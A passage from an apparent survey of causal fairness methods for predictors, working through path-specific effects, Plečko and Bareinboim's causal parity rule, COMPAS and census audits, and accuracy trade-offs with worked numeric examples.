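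The same thing can happen after adaptation, as in the earlier case where men score about 0.58 and women about 0.42. Plečko and Meinshausen base that case on a model with two features, one of them resolving. They report a gap of 0.164 in mean scores and nearly 1 in decisions.

The size of the gap after thresholding depends on how widely the scores spread around those averages. In the paper, the noise in each feature has a variance of 0.05, which would produce a gap of about 0.71. A gap of nearly 1 requires much less noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In both cases, the threshold makes the gap at least four times as large as it was originally.

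A threshold can also shrink a gap. If our lender lowered its threshold to 0.1, it would approve everyone. The gap in decisions would then be zero, while the gap in mean scores would still be 0.20, so limiting one kind of gap doesn't limit the other. *Mind the Gap* argues that whoever decides which group differences a predictor may keep should also decide whether a threshold may enlarge them.

### When the effects have opposite signs

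Plečko and Meinshausen say that, roughly speaking, a larger resolving set leaves more of the protected attribute's effect in the data. This holds in both of their synthetic examples because every feature disadvantages the same group. It can fail if different features favour different groups.

Suppose a lender uses two features, salary and payment record. On a standardised scale, men average 0 on both. Women average 1 point lower on salary and 0.6 points higher on payment record. Each feature has a variance of 1 within each sex, the two are independent, and the probability of repayment is expit(salary + payment record). Men are the baseline. With a threshold of 0.5, the results are:

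| Resolving variables | Parity gap, in percentage points | Women's repayment rate at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.1% |
| Salary | 26.0 | 64.6% |
| Payment record | −16.4 | 26.9% |
| Both | 11.1 | 50.0% |

If the lender starts with salary as its only resolving variable and then adds payment record, the parity gap *falls* from 26.0 to 11.1 points, because women regain the advantage that adaptation had removed.

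Calibration doesn't improve steadily either. With no resolving variables, 40.1% of women who score 0.5 repay, about 10 points below the 50% that calibration requires. The rate is 64.6% when only salary is resolving, about 15 points too high, and 26.9% when only payment record is, 23 points too low. Both choices make calibration at this score worse than having no resolving variables.

When salary is the only resolving variable, the predictor falls outside the range between the two criteria. Its parity gap is more than twice that of the predictor with no fairness constraint, and it underestimates how often women repay. A lender could end up with this predictor by deciding that salary differences are legitimate and differences in payment records are not, without noticing that ruling out payment records removes the one advantage women had. The lender would discover the problem only by measuring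 the parity gap and calibration for each candidate set of resolving variables.

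## What should a predictor do along an allowed causal path?

A decision-maker who calls a variable resolving lets predictions differ between groups because of it, but still has to decide by how much. In our made-up equations, women earn $7,000 less than men on average, $3,000 of it directly because of sex and $4,000 because they have two fewer years of education, each worth $2,000. Suppose an employer accepts the path through education and predicts salaries from education alone. Its predictor won't exhibit unresolved discrimination, whatever value it gives a year of education. If it values each year at $2,000, women's predicted salaries will average $4,000 less than men's. If it values each year at $5,000, they will average $10,000 less, and if it values each year at zero, there will be no gap.

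Only the first follows the rule that Plečko and Bareinboim propose in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. The protected attribute should have no effect on the prediction along a forbidden path, but along an allowed path it should have the same effect on the prediction as on the actual outcome. Earlier work on causal paths also ruled out effects along forbidden paths but placed no restriction on allowed ones.

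### Splitting the gap into three effects

To apply the rule, we need to know how much of a group difference comes through each kind of path. Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables into the protected attribute A, confounders Z, mediators W and the outcome Y. They subtract group 0's mean from group 1's, the reverse of the parity gap defined earlier, so a positive gap now means group 1 has the higher mean prediction.

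In the COMPAS data, group 0 is white defendants and group 1 is everyone else. We can get from one group's mean prediction to the other's in three steps:

1. Start with white defendants and change their race only where it feeds directly into the prediction. Their criminal records stay the same. The change in their mean prediction is the *direct effect*.
2. Now let race affect their criminal records too. This adds the part of the gap that comes through mediators.
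3. Finally, replace these defendants with the actual non-white defendants, who differ in age and sex. This adds the part that comes through confounders.

The formal definitions measure the second and third steps backwards, which gives the *indirect* and *spurious* effects a minus sign. If S(A = 1, W(A = 0)) is the score a person would get with race changed but mediators unchanged, then

direct = E[S(A = 1, W(A = 0)) | A = 0] − E[S(A = 0) | A = 0]

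indirect = E[S(A = 1, W(A = 0)) | A = 0] − E[S(A = 1) | A = 0]

spurious = E[S(A = 1) | A = 0] − E[S(A = 1) | A = 1]

and the intermediate terms cancel to leave

gap = direct − indirect − spurious.

A negative indirect or spurious effect therefore *widens* the gap. The same formulas work for the outcome if we replace S with Y. Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim first published this decomposition in 2018.

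These are averages over hypothetical people, but we can compute them from ordinary data if the graph is right and has no hidden confounding. The direct effect, for instance, is

Σ [E(S | A = 1, z, w) − E(S | A = 0, z, w)] × P(w | A = 0, z) × P(z | A = 0),

summed over all values of z and w. In words, we compare the two groups' predictions for people with the same confounders and mediators, then average the differences over the kinds of people found in group 0. Unlike a fair twin, this average doesn't depend on the assumption that people keep their quantiles.

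The split does depend on the order of the steps, as *Causal Fairness Analysis* points out. Suppose a year of education is worth $2,000 to a man but only $1,000 to a woman:

men's salary = 10 + 2 × education

women's salary = 21 + education.

Men average 14 years of education and earn $38,000, while women average 12 years and earn $33,000. If we start with men and change their sex first, their salary falls to $35,000, and reducing their education by two years then lowers it to $33,000. In this order, the direct part of the gap is $3,000 and the part through education is $2,000. If we change education first, their salary falls to $34,000, and changing their sex then lowers it to $33,000, so the direct part is $1,000 and the part through education is $4,000.

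*Causal Fairness Analysis* suggests averaging the two orders, whereas the 2024 rule uses only one. Among US government employees in the 2018 census data, men earned about $14,000 more than women. The averaged direct effect was $9,980 (± $1,049), the averaged indirect effect was $5,126 (± $778), and the spurious effect was about $1,700.

### What a designer has to do to get sufficiency

Plečko and Bareinboim arrive at the second half of their rule by asking what produces a difference in outcome rates between people with the same score. For a graph without confounders, they prove that

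P(Y = 1 | A = 1, S = s) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, S = s)

is the sum of two terms:

P(Y(A = 1) = 1 | A = 1, S = s) − P(Y(A = 0) = 1 | A = 1, S = s)

P(Y(A = 0) = 1 | S(A = 1) = s) − P(Y(A = 0) = 1 | S(A = 0) = s).

The first term measures how much group membership changes the actual outcomes of people in group 1 who score s. The second compares the outcomes that two sets of people would have in group 0. One set would score s as members of group 1, and the other would score s as members of group 0.

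In the employer's equations, with every path allowed, the best salary prediction in thousands of dollars is 10 + 2 × education − 3 for a woman and 10 + 2 × education for a man. A woman with a predicted salary of $35,000 has 14 years of education, and a man with the same prediction has 12.5. If the woman were a man, she would have 16 years of education and earn $42,000 on average. So the first term is 35 − 42, or −$7,000, and the second is 42 − 35, or +$7,000. They cancel, and men and women with a predicted salary of $35,000 actually earn the same on average.

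The next table repeats the calculation for three predictors. All differences are women's figures minus men's.

| Paths allowed | Gap in mean prediction | First term | Second term | Gap in actual salary at a prediction of $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −$7,000 | −$7,000 | +$7,000 | $0 |
| Only through education | −$4,000 | −$7,000 | +$4,000 | −$3,000 |
| None | $0 | −$7,000 | $0 | −$7,000 |

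The first term is the same in every row because it reflects the effect of sex on actual salaries. The predictions cancel it only if they include that whole effect. If they include only the $4,000 that comes through education, women earn $3,000 less than men with the same prediction.

Lecture slides for *Causal Fairness Analysis* make the stronger claim that a decision-maker controls only the second term. This is exactly true in a linear model, where the attribute has the same effect on everyone. In other models, the designer's score determines who ends up at s, so changing the score can also change the first term.

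Confounders are a bigger limitation, because they leave a third term in the proof. This term compares the outcomes that members of the two groups would have if they were all in group 0 and scored s there. Plečko and Bareinboim leave this case out for clarity and say the essence of the argument doesn't change. But both real datasets they analyse have confounders, so the theorem motivates the rule for those datasets but doesn't prove that the rule ensures sufficiency.

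### Checking a predictor path by path

The researchers call the two halves of the rule *causal statistical parity* and *causal predictive parity*. They combine them in an algorithm that takes the data, a predictor and a business-necessity set. For each of the direct, indirect and spurious effects, the algorithm does the following:

- If the effect is outside the set, estimate it for the prediction. The predictor fails unless the effect is zero.
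- If the effect is in the set, estimate it for both the prediction and the actual outcome. The predictor fails unless the two are equal.

A predictor passes if it meets all three conditions. With a more detailed graph, the user can run the same check on individual paths.

With real data, no estimate is exactly zero and no two are exactly equal, so the user has to test whether the differences are statistically significant. A predictor passes this test more easily when there is less data, because the estimates are less precise. A stricter audit would set a tolerance in advance, say two percentage points, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within it.

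An allowed effect may not need to *equal* the real one. Plečko and Meinshausen's limit on the gap from resolving variables, described earlier, sets only a maximum. Under such a limit, the employer could value a year of education at $1,000 and pass on half of the difference. The equality rule would forbid this, even though "allowed" ordinarily means optional. Requiring equality makes sense if the aim is to stay as close to calibration as possible while blocking the forbidden paths, but a maximum seems enough if the aim is only to prevent discrimination.

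In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim seem to slip into treating their own rule as an upper limit. They imagine a court that allows the indirect effect, report that this effect is lower for Northpointe's COMPAS score than for actual reoffending, and see no concerning violation.

The same paper proves that the score with the smallest expected squared error has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome. If every path is allowed, a well-trained ordinary predictor therefore follows the rule without adjustment. Applying a threshold to the score can break the rule by enlarging the effects, so the paper distinguishes two kinds of permission. Under *weak* business necessity, the score may carry the outcome's effect along a path, but the threshold may not increase or reduce that effect. *Strong* business necessity also allows the threshold to change the effect in either direction.

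### Northpointe's predictions

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the algorithm to the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where the outcome is reoffending within two years. The confounders are age and sex, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. Their imaginary court forbids the direct and indirect effects of race but allows the spurious effect. They compare the predictions of Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, with those of a predictor built using fair data adaptation.

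The estimates below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals from resampling the data. The last row applies the formula for the gap.

| Effect | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's predictions | Adapted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect | −5.06 ± 1.24 | −7.73 ± 1.53 | −0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | −3.17 ± 1.53 | −3.75 ± 1.58 | −2.75 ± 1.22 |
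| Total gap | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

Northpointe's predictions fail on both forbidden effects, since neither interval includes zero. Their spurious effect does not differ significantly from the one for actual reoffending (p = 0.30), so they pass on the allowed path. The adapted predictor passes on all three effects.

The totals show that Northpointe's predictions exaggerate the difference between the groups, which the pass-or-fail results don't show. Non-white defendants' reoffending rate was about 8 points higher than white defendants', but Northpointe's predictions for them were more than 17 points higher. That predicted gap is outside the range between parity and calibration, as it was for the earlier lender that treated only salary as resolving. About 6 of the extra 9.3 points come from the direct effect, which is close to zero for actual reoffending.

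A more lenient court might also allow the indirect effect. Northpointe's predictions would still fail because of the direct effect, and their indirect effect is about one and a half times the real one. Some of the excess may come from the cut-off between high and low risk. *Mind the Gap* finds that thresholding Northpointe's score markedly changes the effects along all three paths, and that a small minority of defendants account for the direct effect.

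The adapted predictor's gap of 2.28 points is close to the 3.17 that the court's choice implies, but 5.9 points smaller than the gap in actual reoffending. By the inequality we derived earlier, the two groups' calibration errors must add up to at least 5.9 points. Plečko and Bareinboim accordingly find that Northpointe's predictions do better than theirs on the iPPM, their measure of sufficiency, and worse on parity.

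They also describe the indirect effect on actual reoffending as a sign of bias in the real world, but the estimate shows only that differences in criminal records account for about 5 points of the gap. Judging how much of this is unjust requires further evidence about policing and prosecution.

These figures all depend on the graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses an algorithm to infer a graph for COMPAS from the data, with some constraints from background knowledge. It compares African-American defendants with all others and counts scores above 5 out of 10 as high. The graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction, and the spurious effect, between 23 and 28 points, makes up the whole gap. Under this graph, the imaginary court would find nothing wrong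 on the forbidden paths. It would only have to check whether race has an equally large spurious effect on reoffending.

### Four business-necessity sets

The court's choice was only one of several, so Plečko and Bareinboim also built adapted predictors for other business-necessity sets. (The paper gives the court's set as the mediators in one place, but the court allowed only the effect through age and sex, so it must be the confounders.) The direct effect is forbidden in all four cases. We can work out the gap that the rule calls for from the estimates for actual reoffending:

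| Allowed | Gap the rule calls for, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Confounders | 3.17 |
| Mediators | 5.06 |
| Both | 8.23 |

The last figure is almost the same as the actual gap of 8.15 because the direct effect on reoffending is so small. Forbidding only the direct effect therefore barely worsens calibration on these data. It would worsen calibration much more on the census data, where most of the salary gap is direct.

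The researchers repeated the adaptation ten times for each set. The predictor with nothing allowed had the smallest parity gap and the largest iPPM, and the predictor with both allowed had the largest gap and the smallest iPPM. The other two fell in between. AUC was lower when less was allowed, and *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) attributes such losses to individual paths.

Plečko and Bareinboim say that the confounders made no major contribution in this experiment. That is a little surprising, since they estimate that the spurious effect accounts for almost two-fifths of the gap in actual reoffending.

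They ran a similar test on the census data, predicting whether a government employee earned more than the median of $42,000. They allowed the confounders (age, race and nationality) but not the direct or indirect effects of sex. An ordinary predictor failed because it had a large direct effect favouring men, much like the outcome itself. The adapted predictor had no significant direct effect, and it had a smaller parity gap and a larger iPPM than the ordinary predictor.

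One census result shows why a pass should be interpreted carefully. Sex had a significant indirect effect on actual pay, but its indirect effect on the ordinary predictor's output was not significantly different from zero, so the predictor passed that part of the test. The best possible score would have reproduced the effect on pay, so either the trained model fell short of that score or the test failed to detect an effect.

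### Has the conflict gone away?

Plečko and Bareinboim claim in the paper's abstract that demographic parity and predictive parity are "not really mutually exclusive" but complementary, because the possible choices of business-necessity set span a spectrum between them. But the original proof still applies to every score on that spectrum.

Passing the algorithm's test doesn't guarantee calibration, even when every path is allowed. If all three effects on the score match those on the outcome, the gap in mean scores equals the base-rate gap. Calibration requires this, but also requires each score to equal the outcome rate among the people in each group who receive it.

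Suppose half the men and half the women who apply to a lender have savings. Sex affects repayment directly, and savings affect it too. The lender's score is accurate for men but uses savings backwards for women:

| Applicants | Share who repay | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Men with savings | 80% | 0.8 |
| Men without savings | 40% | 0.4 |
| Women with savings | 60% | 0.2 |
| Women without savings | 20% | 0.6 |

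Men repay 60% of the time and women 40%, and their mean scores are 0.6 and 0.4. The direct effect of sex is −20 points for both repayment and the score. The indirect effect is zero for both because men and women are equally likely to have savings, and the spurious effect is zero because there are no confounders. The score therefore passes with every path allowed. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve the women who repay 20% of the time and refuse those who repay 60% of the time.

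The researchers' method for constructing a predictor avoids this problem because it minimises squared error subject to the conditions on the three effects. When every path is allowed, the true probability of repayment meets those conditions and has the smallest error, so the method selects it, and the resulting predictor is calibrated. The test is therefore safer to use as a constraint on training than as an audit of someone else's predictor.

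Averages can also hide effects along forbidden paths. The slides for *Causal Fairness Analysis* describe a startup where being a man raises an applicant's chance of being hired by 20 points if he is under 40 and lowers it by 20 points otherwise. Averaged over all applicants, the direct effect is zero. The algorithm averages it over women only, which gives 3.6 points. *Causal Fairness Analysis* recommends repeating the test among people with the same confounder values, which would reveal the full 20 points here.

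Under Plečko and Bareinboim's approach, a designer has to decide which causal paths may carry a group difference, rather than which of two statistical criteria to adopt. The choice of paths is easier to argue about in terms of facts and law.

### Attributes with many values

Each of the three effects compares two groups, which suits an attribute like sex better than one like age. If defendants are aged 18 to 67, there are 50 ages and 1,225 pairs to compare. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) replaces these comparisons with slopes.

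The slope along a path is the product of the slopes along its arrows. For the path age → prior offences → prediction, it is the number of extra offences per year of age multiplied by the change in the prediction per extra offence. Along a forbidden path, this product must be zero for everyone. Along an allowed path, each arrow must have the same slope in the predictor as in the real world, whatever values the other variables take. The definitions cover only paths that follow the arrows from the attribute, so they do not limit spurious effects.

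The two requirements can conflict. Suppose the direct arrow from A to Y is forbidden and the arrow from a mediator W to Y is allowed. Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can meet both requirements if and only if

∂²E[Y | A, W, Z] / ∂W ∂A = 0,

where Z stands for the other direct causes of Y. This means that the effect of W on the outcome must not depend on A.

The reason is simple. A predictor that ignores age must respond to a prior offence in the same way at every age. If an extra offence adds 4 points to a 20-year-old's risk but 1 point to a 50-year-old's, no single response matches both. Conversely, if the condition holds, the expected outcome splits into a part that depends on W and a part that depends on A:

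E[Y | A, W, Z] = g(W, Z) + h(A, Z).

The designer can then fix A at a constant c in the second part. The predictor g(W, Z) + h(c, Z) no longer responds to A, and its slope in W is still correct.

Edström and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong condition. For yes-or-no outcomes, whether it holds also depends on the scale. If the probability of reoffending is expit(A + W), the effect of W on the probability depends on A, so the condition fails. On the log-odds scale, which undoes the expit function, the formula is A + W and the condition holds.

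If the forbidden path runs through a mediator, the designer can sometimes replace the mediator with a version that the attribute doesn't influence and predict from that version, much as fair data adaptation does. This can work even when the condition fails for the outcome, provided that a similar condition holds for the mediator.

### Tuning a compromise

When no predictor meets both requirements, Edström and colleagues look for a compromise. They first train an ordinary neural network, then continue training a copy of it to minimise the sum of three quantities:

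- the distance between the copy's predictions and the original network's
- the size of the slopes along forbidden paths, multiplied by a weight
- the difference between the copy's slopes and the original's along allowed paths, multiplied by a second weight.

The two weights determine which requirement gets priority. The third quantity is what distinguishes the method from simply penalising forbidden effects.

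In one simulation, the outcome was −A + Z + W plus noise, and A was correlated with both Z and W. Only the direct arrow from A was forbidden. When the researchers penalised the forbidden slope alone, it rose from −1 to 0 as intended, but the slopes for W and Z fell from about 1 to about 0.5 because the network was using W and Z as proxies for A. With both penalties, a higher weight brought the forbidden slope closer to zero and the allowed slopes closer to their true values. In a second simulation, where the outcome was A × Z × W plus noise, the condition failed, and reducing the forbidden slope no longer improved the allowed ones.

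They then applied the method to African-American and Caucasian defendants in the COMPAS data. Race, sex and age were all protected, with their direct arrows forbidden and the paths through prior offences and charge degree allowed. The table gives averages over 1,000 resampled datasets:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Forbidden slopes | Error in allowed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
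| Both penalties, weights 10 and 10 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both penalties, weights 10 and 1 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Forbidden slopes only, weight 10 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Protected attributes fixed at typical values | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The ordinary network has no error in the last column because the researchers used its slopes as the standard. If those slopes are wrong, the tuned networks will preserve the mistakes.

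Edström and colleagues consider equal weights the best compromise, and by these measures only a tenth of the forbidden slopes remains. But slopes can be misleading for an attribute with two values, because a network's output can be flat at 0 and at 1 and still rise in between. When the researchers switched only each defendant's recorded race, the log-odds moved by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary network, so more than a quarter of the direct effect of race remained. They recommend using such comparisons instead of slopes for discrete attributes. For a court that forbids any direct use of race, the networks in the third and fourth rows are safer, since their predictions didn't change at all when race was switched.

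### Why one theorem always finds a predictor and the other doesn't

In an appendix, Plečko and Bareinboim state that a predictor satisfying their algorithm exists for any business-necessity set. Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor satisfying their definition often doesn't exist. Both can be right because the first result concerns three averages and the second concerns slopes at every combination of values.

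In the earlier example, a year of education is worth $2,000 to men and $1,000 to women. Suppose the employer forbids the direct effect of sex but allows the path through education. Its predictor must then ignore sex, so it cannot satisfy the slope-based definition, which would require it to predict an increase of both $2,000 and $1,000 for the same year of education.

The average-based rule is easier to satisfy. With men as group 0, $2,000 of the actual gap comes through education. Women have two fewer years of education, so a predictor that adds $1,000 for each year has the right indirect effect. It satisfies the rule even though it undervalues men's education by half.

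If the employer makes women group 0 instead, the part that comes through education is $4,000, and under the same rule the employer must value each year of education at $2,000. Averaging the two orders gives $1,500 per year of education. The employer can always find a predictor that passes, but how much it rewards education depends on which group the employer labels 0.

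## How much accuracy is given up, and would a non-causal method give up less?

Forbidding a causal path usually makes predictions less accurate, because the path carries information about the outcome. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim measure the loss from forbidding each path. Methods that ignore causes can also reach demographic parity, or move partway toward it, and some of them lose less accuracy than causal methods do.

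### The price of each path

Suppose a designer has the best predictor that removes some effects of the protected attribute and keeps the others at their real size. The *path-specific excess loss* of another effect is the rise in prediction error when the designer removes that effect too. If S is the original set of removed effects and S′ is the larger set, then

excess loss (S → S′) = E[L(Ŷ for S′, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ for S, Y)],

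where L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference.

We can work this out for the employer that predicts salaries. To simplify the earlier equations, let's measure education in years above or below the men's average of 14, and salary in thousands of dollars above or below the men's average of $38,000. Then

education = βA + U₁, with β = −2

salary = αA + γ × education + U₂, with α = −3 and γ = 2.

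Both noise terms have a variance of 4, as before, and half the employees are women. Like the paper, we consider only predictions that are weighted sums of sex and education, with no constant added.

| Effects removed | Prediction | Women's mean minus men's | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3A + 2 × education | −7 | 4 |
| Direct | 2 × education | −4 | 8.5 |
| Indirect | −3A | −3 | 28 |
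| Both | 0 for everyone | 0 | 44.5 |

Removing the direct effect costs α²/2 = 4.5. Removing the indirect effect as well costs

β²γ²/2 + αβγ + γ²σ² = 8 + 12 + 16 = 36,

where σ² is the variance of U₁. (The paper prints only half of the middle term, which would give 30.)

The *causal fairness/utility ratio* divides the change in the group gap by the excess loss. The ratio is 0.67 for the direct effect (−2/α, though the paper gives −1/α) and 0.11 for the indirect effect (4/36). Removing the direct effect therefore appears to narrow the gap six times as much per unit of excess loss.

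That comparison depends on the order in which the effects are removed. If the employer removes the indirect effect first, the accuracy loss is 24, and removing the direct effect then adds 16.5. The paper's general definition averages over all possible orders, which gives each effect its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint loss. The average losses are 10.5 for the direct effect and 30 for the indirect effect, so the ratios are 0.29 and 0.13. The direct effect still has the higher ratio, but only by a factor of about two.

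Including spurious effects means training eight predictors and averaging over six orders. The researchers train a neural network for each predictor, with a penalty for any effect that misses its target. They search for the smallest penalty at which tests on separate data no longer detect a violation.

They applied this to three datasets. For the census data they measured error in predicted log salary, and for the other two they measured the loss of AUC.

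| Dataset | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government salaries, 2018 census | Smaller loss, best ratio | Largest loss | Smaller loss |
| COMPAS | Negligible loss | About 12% of AUC, for 5 points off the gap | About 6% of AUC, for 3 points off the gap |
| Credit card defaults | No significant loss | About 5% of AUC, for 1.5 points off the gap | No significant loss |

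On COMPAS, removing the spurious effect reduces the gap slightly more for each unit of AUC lost. The paper's hypothetical team therefore removes the direct and spurious effects and keeps the indirect one. The imaginary court in the previous section instead forbade the indirect effect and allowed the spurious one. The path that can be removed with little loss of accuracy may not be the one people object to. In the credit example, the team keeps the ordinary predictor because it considers the mediators, such as financial history, a legitimate basis for prediction.

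The paper also, oddly, sets the ratio to zero whenever removing an effect leaves the loss unchanged, so a removal that reduced the gap without increasing the loss would rank last. Looking at the gap and the loss separately avoids this.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They point out that researchers who have found little or no trade-off often study equalized odds or calibration, which conflict less with accuracy than demographic parity does.

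### Closing the gap without discarding education

In the employer example, removing both effects means ignoring education entirely. But the employer could keep the part of education that sex doesn't explain, which is how far each person is from their own group's average:

prediction = 2 × (education + 2A).

The gap is again zero, but the mean squared error is 28.5 instead of 44.5. The difference of 16 is γ²σ², the reduction in error from using differences in education among women and among men. Fair data adaptation gives the same prediction if men are the baseline and no variable is resolving.

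This predictor makes the direct and indirect effects cancel instead of removing each one. If we change a man's sex and hold his education fixed, his prediction rises by 4. If we then let his education respond, it falls by 4. The predictor would therefore fail a path-by-path test, even though changing someone's sex has no overall effect on their prediction. Requiring each effect to be zero is a stronger condition, and in this example it gives up much more accuracy.

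Much of the remaining error comes from using men as the baseline, which makes women's predictions $7,000 too high on average. Subtracting $3,500 from everyone's prediction splits the error between men and women and lowers the mean squared error to 16.25. A method that ignores education has a mean squared error of 32.25 when it can also shift every prediction by a constant. Any comparison of causal and non-causal methods therefore depends on which causal method is used and on its baseline.

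### Would everyone prefer a different policy?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that causal constraints can harm the groups that designers want to protect.

Their running example is a college that can admit only a certain share of its applicants. A policy gives each applicant a chance of admission based on race and test score. The value of admitting someone with features x is

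u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the target group, otherwise 0).

The number λ is zero or positive and reflects how much a decision-maker values diversity. One policy *strongly dominates* another if it stays within the budget and has a higher expected total value for every λ.

The main theorem covers several causal definitions of fairness, including *path-specific fairness*, which requires that changing applicants' race along forbidden paths would not change the share of them admitted, often separately for each kind of applicant. For almost every possible distribution of applicants, any policy that meets this requirement has an alternative that strongly dominates it. Exceptions exist, but they are, in a technical sense, vanishingly rare among all possible distributions.

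The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, although they may disagree about diversity. The second is that the values u(x) are spread out, with no large cluster of applicants at exactly the same value.

The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy admits everyone above a threshold, which can differ between groups. With two groups, the policy has only two thresholds. The budget and one fairness requirement determine both, so any further requirement would hold only by coincidence.

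A second theorem shows that the college must admit students by lottery if the requirement has to hold for every combination of recorded features, and if an applicant with any given score might have had any other score had their race been different. The applicants with the highest chance of admission might then have had many different scores, and the average chance across those scores must equal the same maximum. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have that chance too. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group must also have it.

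Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants and found that the best policy under counterfactual fairness gave everyone the same chance of admission. So did the best policy that blocked only the path from race through educational opportunity to test scores. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, admission could depend on age but still not on test scores.

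Suppose our lender has money for 100 loans. A lottery would fund about 50 men and 50 women, of whom about 30 men and 20 women would repay. If the lender instead approved 45 of the men who score 0.8 and the 55 highest-scoring women, more women would get loans, and 67 people would repay on average, compared with about 50 under the lottery.

The lottery result doesn't apply to every causal method. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if changing race shifts each test score by a constant, though they expect such cases to be exceptional. Fair data adaptation relies on an assumption of this kind, quantile preservation, which gives each person a single counterfactual value for a continuous variable instead of a range.

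As stated, the main theorem also doesn't cover Plečko and Bareinboim's direct, indirect and spurious effects. For path-specific fairness, it requires the rule to hold separately for at least two kinds of applicants, while those effects are averages over a whole group or population. Nilforoshan and colleagues nevertheless say that policies under these looser requirements are typically dominated as well.

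Replying that accuracy isn't the only aim is not enough, because u already rewards diversity, and the alternative policies produce both more graduates and more students from the target group. A better reply is that u rewards only results. Our lender's alternative policy refuses 15 men who score 0.8 and approves 15 women who score 0.2. Someone who thinks a lender should not treat applicants differently because of their sex could reject that policy even though it does better on both counts. The theorem does not cover preferences like these.

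The objection is therefore convincing against anyone who adopts a causal constraint to increase diversity or improve outcomes. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend that such people state how much they value each outcome and choose the best policy directly, although they concede that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people value. The objection is much weaker against someone who thinks certain influences on a decision are wrong in themselves.

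### Adaptation against its early competitors

In 2019, Plečko and Meinshausen compared fairadapt with four other methods on the Adult and COMPAS data. They treated no variable as resolving, since the fairness methods they compared it with aim for demographic parity. The four were:

- an ordinary random forest
- a random forest trained without the protected attribute
- *reweighing*, which gives each training record a weight that depends on its group and outcome
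- *reductions*, which searches for weights that keep the classifier's unfairness below a chosen limit.

Reweighing our lender's data would give a weight of 1.25 to each woman who repaid and each man who defaulted, and 0.83 to everyone else. In the weighted data, half of the women and half of the men repay. This method needs no causal graph, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the weighted data will approve men and women at equal rates.

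The researchers randomly split each dataset 20 times, using 75% for training and 25% for testing, and measured accuracy and the parity gap. On Adult, no method beat fairadapt on both measures. On COMPAS, only reweighing did, by a small margin. On Synthetic A, a simulated example with five features, reweighing was more accurate than fairadapt but didn't remove the whole gap.

This is modest evidence in fairadapt's favour. A method with the highest accuracy can't be beaten on both accuracy and parity, however large its parity gap. The choice of model may also account for some of the differences, since reweighing and reductions used logistic regression while the two baselines used random forests.

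Plečko and Meinshausen had also adjusted the Adult data to suit the causal graph. Women in the original sample were younger than men and more likely to be black, which the graph didn't allow for. They therefore kept only white people and matched the men to the women by age, leaving 26,052 of the 48,842 records. The test shows that adaptation can compete on data adjusted to fit its graph, but not how it would do on the full sample.

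### Removing every trace of the group

Another non-causal approach enforces parity by training a model whose internal features contain no information about the protected attribute. Zhao and Gordon attempted this with their second network, which was trained to predict people's sex.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested the approach on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They found that most well-known methods don't actually remove the information. Earlier reports that removal helps may therefore describe models that still contained much of it. For the tabular data they used a method called fair normalizing flows, which did remove most of it. The results below compare an ordinary model with one trained to hide the group:

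| Dataset | AUC | Parity gap | Calibration bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.23 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.22 → 0.44 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.23 → 0.55 |

The researchers calculate calibration bias by subtracting each group's mean score from its outcome rate and taking the difference between the two groups. This equals the difference between the base-rate gap and the mean-score gap, so it must grow as the mean scores converge. On the Adult dataset, the ordinary model had almost no calibration bias. Hiding the group closed most of the parity gap but left one group's scores 23 points too high relative to the other's.

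Parikh and colleagues also tried hiding the group only among people with the same outcome, which aims at equalized odds. On Adult, this kept the AUC at 0.86 but left a parity gap of 0.17. In some experiments, they removed half or three-quarters of the positive cases from the group that had fewer, so losses of this size may not occur with the original data.

Even so, the losses are large, and the employer example suggests one reason. In Parikh and colleagues' setting, the model doesn't take the group as an input. An employer that doesn't know an employee's sex can't tell how her education compares with other women's. To hide sex, it may have to discard education, including the part that helps distinguish one woman from another.

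### Setting a tolerance

Designers who can use the group label have an option that gives up less accuracy. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) take an ordinary score, find each person's rank within their group, and replace the score with an adjusted value for that rank. A *tolerance* limits how far apart the two groups' adjusted scores may be. A tolerance of zero means exact parity, and a large enough one leaves the scores unchanged.

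The limit applies to the *Wasserstein distance*, which compares people at the same rank in the two groups. Wang and colleagues consider three versions, based on the average gap across ranks, the root-mean-square gap and the largest gap. For squared error and two groups, each has a simple solution:

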